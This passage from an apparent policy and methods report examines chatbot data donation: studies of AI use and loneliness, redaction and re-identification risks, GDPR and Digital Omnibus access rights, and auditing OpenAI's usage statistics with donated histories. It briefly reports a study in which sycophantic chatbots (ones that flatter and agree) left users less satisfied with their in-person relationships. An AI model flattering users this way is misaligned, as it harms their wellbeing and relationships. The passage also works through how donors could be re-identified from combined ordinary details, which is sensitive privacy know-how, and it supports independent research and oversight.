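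This is much better evidence of an effect than a correlation in donated histories, but the effect is small and has other possible explanations. The participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Those who complied earned a bonus of $80 in the 14-day group and $5.71 in the one-day group, and the larger bonus could have improved their mood or paid for an evening out. It may also explain why the final survey was completed by 86% of the 14-day group but only 74% of the one-day group. The researchers report that other methods of analysis, including one that adjusted for the uneven dropout, gave similar estimates.

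The experiment also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The most dependent users would probably have refused, so the results may not apply to them.

Donated usage data provided a useful check on participants' own reports, which would otherwise have been the only evidence that the break had changed their habits. In the follow-up survey, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group. But ChatGPT data shared by 326 participants showed no reliable difference between the groups in messages, sessions or time. The data covered only ChatGPT, and any difference may have been too small to detect in that sample.

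Outsiders can study which part of an AI product affects people by building a chatbot and varying its features. An experiment in which people stop using AI can't show this. *Tailored to you* (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss relationships with one of three chatbots over five days. One remembered a person's earlier sessions, another received a summary of a questionnaire they had completed, and the third had no information about them.

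*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes a longer experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who assigned people to chatbots that were more or less sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). After three weeks, people with the more sycophantic chatbots were less satisfied with their in-person interactions. These designs can isolate the effect of a single feature, but people may treat a researcher's chatbot differently from one they chose and have used for years.

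### The OpenAI and MIT study

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined company logs with a randomised trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. In the log analysis, classifiers searched more than three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection. OpenAI used its internal user identifiers to link the logs to 4,076 answers from a pop-up survey in November 2024. People who called ChatGPT a friend tended to have more emotional conversations.

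The comparison between survey answers and conversations covered only about 400 users, because few people both answered the survey and wrote mainly in English. This linked sample was smaller than the 766 histories in the depression study, even though ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time. The survey also asked mostly about people's attitudes to ChatGPT rather than their loneliness or health.

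The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 completed it. Each participant received a special ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's own choice).

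Comparing the two parts shows how ordinary usage records can mislead. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations from the logs, most emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats. The trial randomly assigned people to voice or text and found no clear evidence that voice made their conversations more emotional. The researchers infer that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. Donated histories would contain the same pattern, and an analyst could easily mistake it for an effect of voice.

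*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's full results. At the end, people assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people assigned to text, after adjustment for daily time spent using it. The differences in loneliness were only 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

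That adjustment makes the result harder to interpret, because the version people received affected how long they used it. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If an engaging voice keeps people talking longer, and the extra talking makes them lonelier, an analysis that compares only people with equal usage would leave out that harm. The simplest estimate of a version's overall effect compares the groups as the researchers assigned them, without adjusting for usage.

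The trial's most alarming result was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished lonelier and more emotionally dependent. Because participants chose how long to spend instead of being randomly assigned a time, Fang and colleagues call this a correlation. They also warn that the small overall fall in loneliness during the trial could reflect holidays or the season, since every participant used a chatbot and there was no group without one for comparison. The later experiment in which people gave up AI came closer to providing such a group.

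### What developers can vary and what donors can add

A developer can randomise the product itself. It can give some accounts a warmer personality, a longer memory or a different model, leave everything else unchanged, and record what happens. Researchers working with donors can't assign them unreleased versions of a product such as ChatGPT. They can randomise only what users control, such as whether they use the product, whether they type or speak, and perhaps whether they turn off its memory.

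OpenAI's researchers argue that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and should choose to take part. A developer that follows this rule is limited to volunteers in these experiments, just as a donation study is.

Donors can supply much that the logs lack. At the time of the OpenAI and MIT study, ChatGPT didn't collect information such as users' gender or earlier experience with AI. Some users' conversations became more emotional over time, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or something in the users' lives caused this. Researchers can ask donors about this directly. Donors can also add health questionnaires, work records and histories from other chatbots, and let researchers read what they wrote.

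Researchers could combine the two kinds of evidence without the developer releasing its logs. If the developer randomly assigned users to the versions it was testing, and each export recorded the user's version, independent researchers could survey donors and compare the groups. The comparison would be fair even if donors didn't resemble all users, provided that the version didn't influence who donated. The result would estimate the effect on people like the donors, which could differ from the effect on everyone else.

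## Consent, privacy and the legal right to the record

Premise 3 of the case for donation is that users can obtain their records and lawfully share them. Users can now easily obtain their conversation history from services that offer a download, but sharing it lawfully is harder, partly because people tell chatbots about other people.

### Whose data a conversation is

The New York University researchers who proposed chatbot donation in 2023 held that chatbot logs raise no problem of other people's data. They were right that only the user and the chatbot write a chatbot history, whereas a social media history can contain messages from friends who never agreed to join a study.

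Users often write about other people. Karnam and colleagues had GPT-4o label the personal data in their donors' messages and found information about family or friends in 12.8% of turns. Only locations were more common, at 12.9%. Health information appeared in 11.7%.

The paper describes the 12.8% as a share of all turns, but its other figures make that uncertain. It reports that only 22% of turns contained any personal data, yet the five most common types add up to almost 60%. If these are all shares of all turns, the average turn with personal data contained nearly three types. If the 12.8% is instead a share of the turns with personal data, only about 2.8% of all turns mentioned family or friends, which would still be more than 20,000 turns from 300 people.

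Either figure is enough to reject the 2023 claim, but neither measures how often a donation could harm someone. To anyone who knows the donor, "my sister has stopped taking her lithium" reveals far more than "my sister is coming to dinner." Removing the sister's name wouldn't help, because a reader who knows the donor's identity can work out hers. Users also paste in emails and ask for help replying, which puts other people's own words into the history.

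A donor whose chat logs mention a sister can't consent on her behalf. Under the GDPR, information about an identifiable person is that person's data, whoever wrote it down. Researchers can't realistically ask every relative, so they need another legal basis for keeping these passages, such as a university's task of doing research in the public interest. They don't have to inform each person if that would take disproportionate effort, provided they protect the data. This is a fair compromise when the researchers are studying the donor, but it would be much harder to defend in a study that set out to learn about donors' partners.

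Employers may also have a claim to the record. Information about a business or project appeared in 11.5% of turns, and a donor who has promised to keep an employer's documents confidential can't release them just by consenting to the study. Researchers can ask donors to remove such conversations, but they will then underestimate how much people use chatbots for work.

### What donors can agree to

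Few donors know exactly what is in the file they hand over. Checking the average history donated to Karnam and colleagues would take nearly eight hours at one minute per conversation, for a payment of $5. Tools such as Port let donors search their files, but donors can only search for subjects they remember.

"Consent" also has two meanings here. Research ethics requires that people agree to take part in a study. Under the GDPR, consent is one of several legal grounds for holding someone's data, and a person who has given it can withdraw it at any time. Researchers can act on a withdrawal only while they know which file belongs to whom. Destroying the list that links names to files protects donors if the data leak, but it also makes withdrawal impossible, so donors should know in advance when the researchers will destroy it.

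Donors may also reveal things they never stated. Someone who asks about nausea, folic acid and maternity leave has probably disclosed a pregnancy, even if they search the file for "pregnant" before uploading it and find nothing to remove.

### Health information that survives redaction

Many research teams rely on software to redact names, places and phone numbers. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* gives some evidence of what remains after redaction. Its 1,252 donors from India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria supplied 202,590 redacted conversations, of which the researchers analysed 179,057 from 1,057 people. The researchers report excluding people with ten or fewer messages. That can't account for all 23,533 missing conversations, because 195 such people would have had at most about 1,950.

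The researchers ran Llama 3.3, a Meta model, offline so that no AI company would receive the text. It read each user's messages, assigned every conversation to one of seven health categories or to none, and scored the privacy risk from 1 to 5. About 21% of conversations contained personal health information, and 3.6% scored 4 or 5. Among the health conversations, 16% described symptoms, 8.6% named a hospital or doctor, and 8.1% concerned a stigmatised condition such as a mental illness or a sexually transmitted infection. Llama also flagged 632 conversations for direct clinical identifiers, such as a patient number.

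Redaction should have removed many of these details. The simplest explanation is that it missed them, but Llama may also have based some labels on the placeholders. A message about "Dr [PERSON] at [LOCATION]" shows that someone saw a doctor without revealing which one. Two researchers reviewed 200 cases and accepted Llama's label in 94% of them. This doesn't show whether redaction failed, because a label can be correct even when the identifying detail has been removed.

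The scores don't measure how easily someone could identify a donor. The instructions gave the highest score to any highly sensitive condition, so "I have HIV" could score 5 with no other detail, while a message giving the writer's age and job would score 2. Llama also had to treat symptoms as the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so a parent's question about a child's rash would count as the parent's illness. Nobody tried to re-identify a donor, so the study is better evidence of how much sensitive material donated files contain than of how many donors are at risk.

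The risk of identification comes mostly from combinations of ordinary details. Suppose a history reveals that the donor is a 34-year-old woman who teaches, has twins and lives in a city of 400,000 people. About 200,000 residents are women, and if one in 80 of them is 34, that leaves 2,500. If one in 50 of those teaches, and one in 50 of those teachers has twins, only one person fits. Redaction software would remove the city's name, but a question about its football club could still reveal it.

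Redaction also has to succeed every time. If a history mentions the donor's name 40 times and the software catches each mention with 98% probability, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%.

The researchers also examined 7,051 notes that ChatGPT had saved about 766 donors, and Llama flagged health disclosures in 41% of them. That figure is probably too high, since Llama also scored 82% of the notes as no risk, and most of the supposed disclosures were details such as age, gender or occupation. The share of notes with high risk scores (3.63%) was almost the same as the share of conversations (3.62%), although the researchers argue that memory amplifies the risk of re-identification.

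A single note can still combine details that a user revealed weeks apart. One example in the paper, which the researchers altered to protect the donor, describes a 52-year-old who runs a family farm and attends a local programme for severe depression. The note contains no name for redaction software to remove. Researchers who don't need the notes should leave them out.

Redaction makes researchers less likely to recognise someone by accident, but it doesn't make a long chat history anonymous. The GDPR still applies as long as someone could reasonably identify the person, so researchers need other safeguards.

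### What each safeguard costs

Karnam and colleagues store their donors' files on secure servers, share them with no third parties, and have promised to delete them within three years of the project's end. They also published their code. They sent the conversations to GPT-4o for labelling through an educational account, whose data OpenAI doesn't use to improve its models, and reasoned that OpenAI had already received the conversations. That reasoning is sensible, but resending the conversations could give OpenAI chats that a donor had since deleted. Using GPT-4o also meant that the audited company's model labelled the evidence. The health researchers avoided both problems by running Llama offline, but this limited them to a model small enough for their computers.

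Other studies filter the data on the donor's device or release only counts. Studies can also keep the data in a secure room or on a secure remote computer system, where approved outsiders can analyse it but can't take copies. Staff check the results before releasing them. Each of these safeguards makes some part of a study harder to check.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What becomes harder to check |
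|---|---|---|
| Filtering on the donor's device | Researchers receiving what the donor removes | Whether the missing material would change the result |
| Redaction | Casual recognition of a donor | Whether a named person or place exists |
| Secure room | Copying and most leaks | Little, but only for people whom the room's managers approve |
| Deletion date | Leaks and new uses after that date | Any finding that someone questions later |
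| Sharing only counts | Outsiders reading the conversations | Whether the classifier labelled them correctly |

Donation researchers can therefore have the same problem as AI companies, because outsiders can't fully check a study that withholds its conversations. A university may have less reason than a company to slant the result, but it can make the same mistakes with a classifier.

A secure room is the best compromise for most studies. Before the deletion date, a second team could label a random sample of the conversations there and publish how often its labels matched the first team's. At 80% agreement, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points with 500 conversations, and about 11 with the 50 that Karnam and colleagues used to test GPT-4o.

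An advantage of donation over company logs is that donors keep their own files and can give the same export to a second team. Researchers could therefore ask at the start whether donors would agree to a later request. Donors would still have some of the evidence even after the first team had deleted everything.

### What European law gives a donor

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation whether it holds personal data about them and obtain a copy. The organisation must also explain why it uses the data, who receives it and how long it expects to keep it. It normally has a month to respond, with up to two more for complex requests, and the first copy is free. A ChatGPT user in the EU could ask for saved notes or safety flags on the account as well as conversations, although OpenAI could withhold some material to protect other people's rights or its trade secrets.

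Article 20 of the GDPR, the right to data portability, covers only data that the person has "provided" to an organisation, and only if the organisation processes them automatically under a contract or with the person's consent. European regulators interpret "provided" to include records of a person's activity but not conclusions that the organisation has drawn. A user's prompts clearly qualify and safety flags probably don't. The chatbot's replies are a harder case, because the user prompted them but didn't write them.

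Article 20 adds a right to receive the data in a machine-readable file and pass it on to another organisation. If the user asks, the company must send the file there directly where technically feasible. This could be valuable for donation research, because donors would have no opportunity to forge or edit a history that went directly from OpenAI to a university.

Donors don't currently have to justify an access request. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dentist had to give a patient who suspected malpractice a free first copy of his dental records, even though the patient's purpose had nothing to do with data protection. The same reasoning protects someone who requests a chat history to give it to researchers.

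But the GDPR doesn't protect everyone who has donated a history. Karnam and colleagues describe all 300 of their donors as exercising GDPR rights, but 149 lived in the United States. So did about a third of the 80 donors in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. The GDPR generally doesn't give people living in the United States rights against an American company, so these donors probably got their files under OpenAI's policy or state law.

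### What Americans can demand

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 15, but several states have passed privacy laws with a right of access. California's law lets residents ask larger businesses for the specific pieces of personal information collected about them. The state's attorney general said in 2022 that this includes inferences a business has drawn about a person, which could help a donor obtain a chatbot's notes about them. Virginia's law also gives a right of access, but its right to a portable copy covers only data that the person provided. In states without such a law, users mostly depend on what the company chooses to offer.

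A company's export feature can give users quite a lot of their data. The donors in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, all from outside the EU and the United States, used OpenAI's export feature to download their complete histories. For a study of ordinary conversations, it made no difference whether they also had a legal right to those histories.

A company can change what its export contains. By September 2026 OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's default list of saved notes with a summary, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports that, to its researchers' knowledge, the export no longer contained the notes. The download may therefore no longer be enough to repeat the studies of ChatGPT's memory. Donors in the EU or California could make a legal request for the missing data, but elsewhere this option would depend on local law.

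### The proposal to restrict access requests

The European right of access may soon become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Companies can already refuse an access request, or charge for it, if it is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The proposal would let them do the same when a person abuses the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive.

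This wording appears in the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft of 22 June from the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments. The draft marks changes to the Commission's text. In the explanatory part of its proposal, the Commission also treats "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive. A donor who asks for everything a company holds could easily fit that description.

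The Commission's examples show why some limit is reasonable. In one, a person tries to provoke a company into refusing a request in order to claim compensation. In another, someone makes a request and offers to withdraw it in return for a benefit. These tactics protect nobody's privacy, and answering such requests can be expensive for a small firm that has to search its emails by hand. The argument for a limit is weaker for a large AI company that already has an automated export. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That total covers many other changes, so it doesn't show how much abusive requests cost.

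Critics object that the purpose test would also apply to people with good reasons for requesting their data. *Beyond Simplification*, a paper from EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, argues that the test would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination and unlawful uses of data. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to four past cases. In one, six Uber drivers had asked for their data and for information about how Uber's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. An Amsterdam appeal court upheld claims by the drivers in 2023, as it did in a similar case against the ride-hailing company Ola. Under the proposal, a company could reply that such drivers were gathering evidence for an employment dispute rather than protecting their data.

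The study comes from a trade-union body, and it shows what companies could argue but doesn't establish how courts would rule. Even so, the Uber case closely resembles an AI audit, because the drivers used their right of access to find out how a company's algorithms treated them. To stop people from charging money to withdraw their access requests, the Commission would not need to ask whether everyone else's purpose was data protection.

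### Where the Council and Parliament stand

The Council's June draft removes the purpose test and would let a company refuse on this ground only if it could demonstrate an "abusive intention". Examples include provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation, and sending excessive numbers of similar requests solely to harm the company. Under the draft, repeated requests are not automatically excessive, and the Commission's sentence about overly broad requests appears to have been dropped.

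The Commission's proposed new ground for refusal covers only requests under Article 15, while the Council's draft would also cover other GDPR rights, including portability. The draft's examples of abuse also include using a right with the intention of adversely affecting court proceedings. An AI company might cite that example against a bereaved family seeking chat records for a lawsuit, although collecting evidence for a court is different from disrupting its proceedings.

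The Council of the European Union announced its agreed negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that governments kept the existing definition of personal data and addressed AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports much the same and adds that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Neither article mentions access requests. Rudl says the data-protection terms matched a compromise from early October, so the wording on access may have changed since the June draft. That draft shows which way the governments were moving, but not what they finally agreed.

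Parliament has not yet taken a position. Two of its committees are working jointly on the proposal, under Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the privacy provisions alone. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it can begin negotiating with the Council and the Commission. The current rules apply until the three agree and the changes take effect.

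### What the versions would mean for donation studies

| Version | Could a company refuse a donor's request? |
|---|---|
| Current GDPR | Not merely because the donor wants to help researchers |
| Commission, November 2025 | Possibly, by arguing that donation is not data protection or that the request is too broad |
| Council draft, June 2026 | Only by demonstrating an abusive intention |
| Parliament | No position yet |

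Donors would have a reasonable answer even under the Commission's version. The text requires an abuse of the right, not just an additional purpose, and a person can want both to know what a company holds about them and to share it. But the company would first decide whether to refuse a request. Someone who expected $5 for a donation would have little reason to spend months on a complaint, so many donors would probably drop out. Companies would also have the most reason to refuse when they feared what an audit would find.

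The Council's June wording would be much safer for researchers. A study that prompted hundreds of people to send identical requests might resemble the draft's example of harassment, but the requests would be made for research rather than solely to harm the company. Researchers could reduce the risk further by spreading requests over several weeks and asking only for the data they need.

None of these versions would require companies to remove their download buttons, so studies of ordinary conversations could continue. Studies of safety flags, saved notes and other data that exports leave out are at greater risk. Premise 3 is therefore secure for most conversation text, as long as companies keep offering downloads and researchers protect the other people mentioned in the conversations. For the rest of the record, whether the premise holds depends heavily on where the donor lives and how the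 negotiations end.

### The dispute over what counts as research

The GDPR gives scientific research some freedoms that other activities lack. For example, researchers can often reuse personal data collected for a different purpose. But the regulation's operative articles don't define scientific research, and the Digital Omnibus would add a definition.

The Commission's definition of scientific research is broad. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) quotes the full text, which includes work that supports innovation, such as technological development, and allows research to serve a commercial interest. The research must aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing and follow the ethical standards of its field. EDRi objects that large companies could present commercial AI development as research and reuse personal data with fewer safeguards.

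Governments have changed their position on whether to define research. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to remove the definition. The June draft included one again, with stricter conditions: research would have to be autonomous and independent, follow a systematic method and produce "verifiable and transparent results".

The word "verifiable" could matter to donation researchers who let nobody else see their data. The draft's explanatory text mentions publishing results but not the underlying data, so a confidential dataset shouldn't disqualify a study. Letting a second team check the labels in a secure room would strengthen the case that the study is verifiable. The independence condition could be a greater obstacle for a study whose findings an AI company had to approve.

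In Parliament, the two lead members have proposed opposing definitions. Salla's follows the broad definition of research and development used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Kaljurand's would cover only autonomous work in the public interest and omits the sentence about commercial interests. Other members want no definition at all, or want the law to state that AI training does or doesn't count. Wyber, writing from the standpoint of Knowledge Rights 21, which represents researchers, universities and libraries, argues that without a definition, courts and regulators would have to decide case by case, leaving researchers with the uncertainty they already face.

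A university's donation study should qualify under either lead member's definition. A company that buys chat histories and supplies them to clients would be more likely to qualify under Salla's than under Kaljurand's. A broader definition would make it easier for someone holding donated files to reuse them to develop a commercial product and call it research. Researchers can guard against this by promising in the consent form that nobody will use the files to train a product, and by including the same condition in their contracts with anyone who receives the data.

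## Donation compared with developer logs and granted access

Outsiders can now partly check company reports on how people use chatbots, contrary to premise 2 of the case for donation. To do this, they need to know how a company made its counts, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published many of the instructions they use to sort conversations. Outsiders can apply those instructions to donated conversations.

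### How OpenAI counted ChatGPT's uses

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) uses about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They come from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, so the study leaves out business and university accounts. It also leaves out deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, and users who were logged out, gave their age as under 18, or had refused to let OpenAI train models on their messages.

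OpenAI took one message from each conversation, and a program removed identifying details. GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, then classified the message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. It labeled whether the message was part of someone's job, which of 24 topics it concerned, and whether the user was asking for information, getting the chatbot to do a task, or expressing a view or feeling. None of the researchers saw the text.

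By July 2025, ChatGPT's users were sending 18 billion messages a week. The share unrelated to work had risen from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together accounted for about 77% of use. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular series. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 and adds the cheaper Go plan, but still excludes business accounts and the coding product Codex. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides the summary figures as a free download that anyone may reuse with attribution.

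### Anthropic's method

Anthropic's Clio system, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, starts without a fixed list of topics. Like Google's pipeline for its ATLAS report, it groups summaries of conversations and drops the smallest groups. Claude writes the summaries and then gives each group a title and description.

The Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring series, uses Clio to match conversations to the tasks in different jobs. Its January 2026 edition also sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use. Like OpenAI, Anthropic publishes some of its instructions. For example, an appendix by Anthropic (2025) gives the definitions and prompts behind its study of people who turn to Claude for support, advice and companionship.

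An outsider can apply a fixed label such as "coursework" to donated histories, but Clio's groups are harder to reproduce because they depend on the whole collection of conversations. If an auditor ran the same software on a few hundred donated histories, the groups would be different. The auditor could instead sort the donated conversations into Anthropic's published groups, but would then have to decide what to do with conversations that fit none of them.

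OpenAI contrasts its 4.2% figure for programming with an earlier Anthropic finding that programming made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations. It attributes the gap partly to differences between the two products' users. Anthropic also counted only conversations that might involve an occupational task, which leaves out much of the personal use in OpenAI's total.

### What outsiders can check

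| Part of OpenAI's report | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Number of accounts and messages | No, the count comes from developer logs |
| Whether OpenAI drew the sample as described | No |
| What each topic means | Yes, from the published instructions |
| Accuracy of the labels | Partly, on public conversations |
| Share of messages on each topic | Partly, with donated histories |
| Users' satisfaction with the answers | No, OpenAI kept this instruction secret |

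The fourth row is possible because OpenAI also labelled 100,000 messages from WildChat and released the results. Anyone can read those messages and judge whether the labels are right. OpenAI's own test used only 149 WildChat conversations, and the human labellers often disagreed with each other, according to a commentary on *How People Use ChatGPT*. Their agreement on topics scored 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

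The instructions show why people disagree. A GitHub user, cipherself (2025), reposted them with their examples in *openai-classifier-prompts*. They give "How do black holes work?" as an example of tutoring, which OpenAI counts as practical guidance, and "What is regenerative agriculture?" as an example of a request for specific information, which it counts as seeking information. Most people would struggle to say how the two questions differ, so the boundary between OpenAI's two largest categories is partly arbitrary.

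### Repeating the count on donated histories

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have already tried the most direct check. In a study with the same title as OpenAI's, *How People Use ChatGPT*, they applied OpenAI's topic instructions, using the same model (GPT-5-mini), to 202,590 conversations from 1,252 donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The table shows their results beside OpenAI's figures for two dates.

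| Topic | Donors, December 2022 to February 2026 | OpenAI, July 2024 | OpenAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.8% | About 29% | About 29% |
| Seeking information | 22.0% | 14% | 24% |
| Writing | 21.5% | 36% | 24% |
| Technical help | 8.5% | 12% | About 5% |

The donors were paid online workers in four countries, yet their figures are close to OpenAI's for July 2025. Compared with OpenAI's figures for July 2024, they would seem to write far too little, with a gap of 14.5 percentage points instead of the 2.5 for July 2025. An auditor who picked the wrong month could therefore accuse OpenAI of a large error that did not exist.

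Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say their donors were slightly more likely than OpenAI's users to seek information and to write, and less likely to ask for technical help. OpenAI's July 2025 figures show the opposite for all three. The researchers may have compared their donors with a later OpenAI release, but the 2025 paper doesn't support their description of writing at either date.

### Causes of disagreement to rule out

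A difference between donated data and a company's report is evidence that the company made a mistake only after the auditor has accounted for more ordinary explanations.

| Possible cause | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Period | Compare each month of the donated histories with the same month of Signals |
| Plan | Ask donors which plan they had, and remove business accounts |
| Country | Compare donors with others in their own country where OpenAI publishes the figure |
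| Exclusions | Ask donors whether they had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages |
| Counting unit | Draw and label messages exactly as OpenAI did |
| Self-selection | Weight donors by age and gender, then test how different non-donors would have to be |

Matching by country is becoming easier. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* uses Signals data on users' ages in 111 countries, but age data doesn't help check a claim about topics.

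The shares of messages that OpenAI reports are probably closer to shares of conversations, because OpenAI picked conversations at random and then took one message from each. It adjusted for the number of messages sent each day but describes no adjustment for the length of a conversation. Suppose 90 conversations contain two messages each about facts, and ten contain 42 messages each about writing a novel. Writing makes up 70% of the messages but would make up only 10% of a sample drawn this way.

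This makes the comparison with Roy Chowdhury and Garimella fairer, since they labelled conversations, but they labelled each one from its first five exchanges, while OpenAI used a message from anywhere in the conversation. If a user began by asking about a historical event and later asked for an essay on it, the two methods could produce different labels. An auditor with the full text can avoid this difference by copying OpenAI's procedure.

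### When the definitions differ

Small differences in the definition of work can produce large gaps in its measured share. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) classified more than half of 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat as work, compared with 27% of messages in OpenAI's figures for June 2025. But Ma and colleagues counted academic activity as work, while OpenAI's instruction refers to "work/employment". Among the donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, work made up 20.8% of conversations and coursework 19.6%. Counting coursework as work would almost double the share of work, to 40.4%.

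WildChat's unusual users probably also widened the Australian gap. An earlier version of *How People Use ChatGPT*, the donation study, found that WildChat overstated programming by four to seven times compared with a broader sample.

The donated conversations and OpenAI's data also differ on what people want from a reply. In OpenAI's data, the share of messages asking for information rose to 51.6% between July 2024 and June 2025, while requests to carry out a task fell from about 46% to 34.6%. Among the donors, requests for information declined over time and requests for tasks stayed roughly level. Donors' expressive conversations grew to about a fifth of the total in every country, while the latest OpenAI figure in the paper is 13.8% of messages.

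Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first and last three active months of 449 people and found that the expressive share rose by 13.7 percentage points, so the donors' trend did not come from changes in who was in the sample. But they had changed OpenAI's definition of "expressing" from messages that ask for neither information nor a task to messages that share emotions, statements or reflections.

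Their classifier also often applied the expressive label wrongly. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 35% of the conversations labelled expressive belonged in that category. If a fifth of all conversations received the label, only about 7% received it correctly, though the classifier would also have missed some expressive conversations. Many of the mislabelled conversations may have been ones in which people described a worry and then asked about it. As such conversations became more common, the classifier would have labelled more of them expressive instead of "asking", which could explain why asking fell among donors while it rose in OpenAI's data.

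Categories developed separately are even harder to compare. Role-play made up 6.4% of the conversations that Karnam and colleagues collected, sixteen times OpenAI's 0.4% for games and role-play. But the donors were all heavy users, and the researchers let software form the topics instead of using OpenAI's list. OpenAI also has a separate category for writing fiction, which may include some conversations that Karnam and colleagues would have counted as role-play. To find out how much of the gap is real, someone would need to classify the 138,000 donated conversations using OpenAI's instructions.

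### What agreement would prove

If an auditor matched the month, plan and country, and the donated and published topic shares agreed to within two or three percentage points, a large misreport would be unlikely. For example, if OpenAI had published 10% for writing when the true figure was 24%, a few hundred ordinary donors should have exposed it. But the test would be too imprecise to catch a company that reported 4% for programming when the true figure was 6%.

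Two errors could also cancel out. If people who write a lot are less likely to donate, but the auditor's method overcounts writing, the auditor's figure could match OpenAI's by chance. An auditor can guard against this by comparing many figures, such as the shares for each age group and each month, because the errors are unlikely to cancel in all of them.

When the company and the auditor use the same model with the same instructions, they make the same mistakes, so agreement between their results doesn't show that the labels are right. If GPT-5-mini tends to treat questions about symptoms as requests for general facts, both will undercount health questions and their results will still agree. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that their labeling model comes from the company whose product they are studying.

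The main advantage of donated conversations is that people can read them. A team could label a few hundred donated messages by hand and see how much the topic shares change after correction. It could also sort the messages with a rival company's model. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did something similar, deriving topics from the data and using models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for different steps. They found that Urdu–English translation was the largest single use in Pakistan (7.2% of conversations). OpenAI's list would put this use under translation in general.

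If the figures still disagree after all these steps, the auditor should run the classifier on the 100,000 WildChat messages that OpenAI has already labelled. If its labels differ from OpenAI's, the model or the instructions have probably changed. If they match, either the donors are still unusual or OpenAI's sample isn't what the company described. The auditor can't tell which from the donated files alone, but would have a specific question to put to OpenAI or a regulator.

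### How independent a donated record is

When users donate their conversations, OpenAI doesn't choose which researchers receive them, which questions those researchers ask or whether they publish the answers. Its staff also don't process the conversations on the way to the researchers. By contrast, OpenAI's scheme for economists requires researchers to coordinate publication through a company review.

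But the company still designs the export, so it decides which fields to include and can remove them later, as happened to ChatGPT's saved notes. Donation is therefore strongest as an independent check on the text of conversations, which donors can compare with what they see on the screen. It is a weaker check on fields that only the company can verify, such as the name of the model that answered.

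A company that wanted to mislead auditors by altering exports would have to alter everyone's files and hope that nobody noticed. Many people download their data for other reasons, and the company usually can't tell which files will reach a researcher. If it sent files directly to a university, it would know which ones auditors would read. For a study of the company's honesty, a download by the donor may therefore be safer, despite the risk of forgery.

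### Access under the Digital Services Act

European law may soon give some researchers access to evidence that no donor has. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It was the first AI chatbot to fall under the law's strictest rules, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. OpenAI's new duties start in January 2027.

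Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request data that isn't public. They apply to a national regulator (Ireland's, in OpenAI's case) and must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The research must help people understand "systemic" risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, minors or mental health, or assess what the company does about them. A study of suicidal users could qualify, but a study of how many people ask for recipes probably would not, so donation can answer some ordinary questions that this right doesn't cover.

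Access is subject to safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). OpenAI can ask the regulator to amend a request on these grounds, but it must suggest another way to provide the data or suggest other data that would serve the purpose. The regulator then decides, which gives researchers more protection than a voluntary scheme in which the developer makes the final decision.

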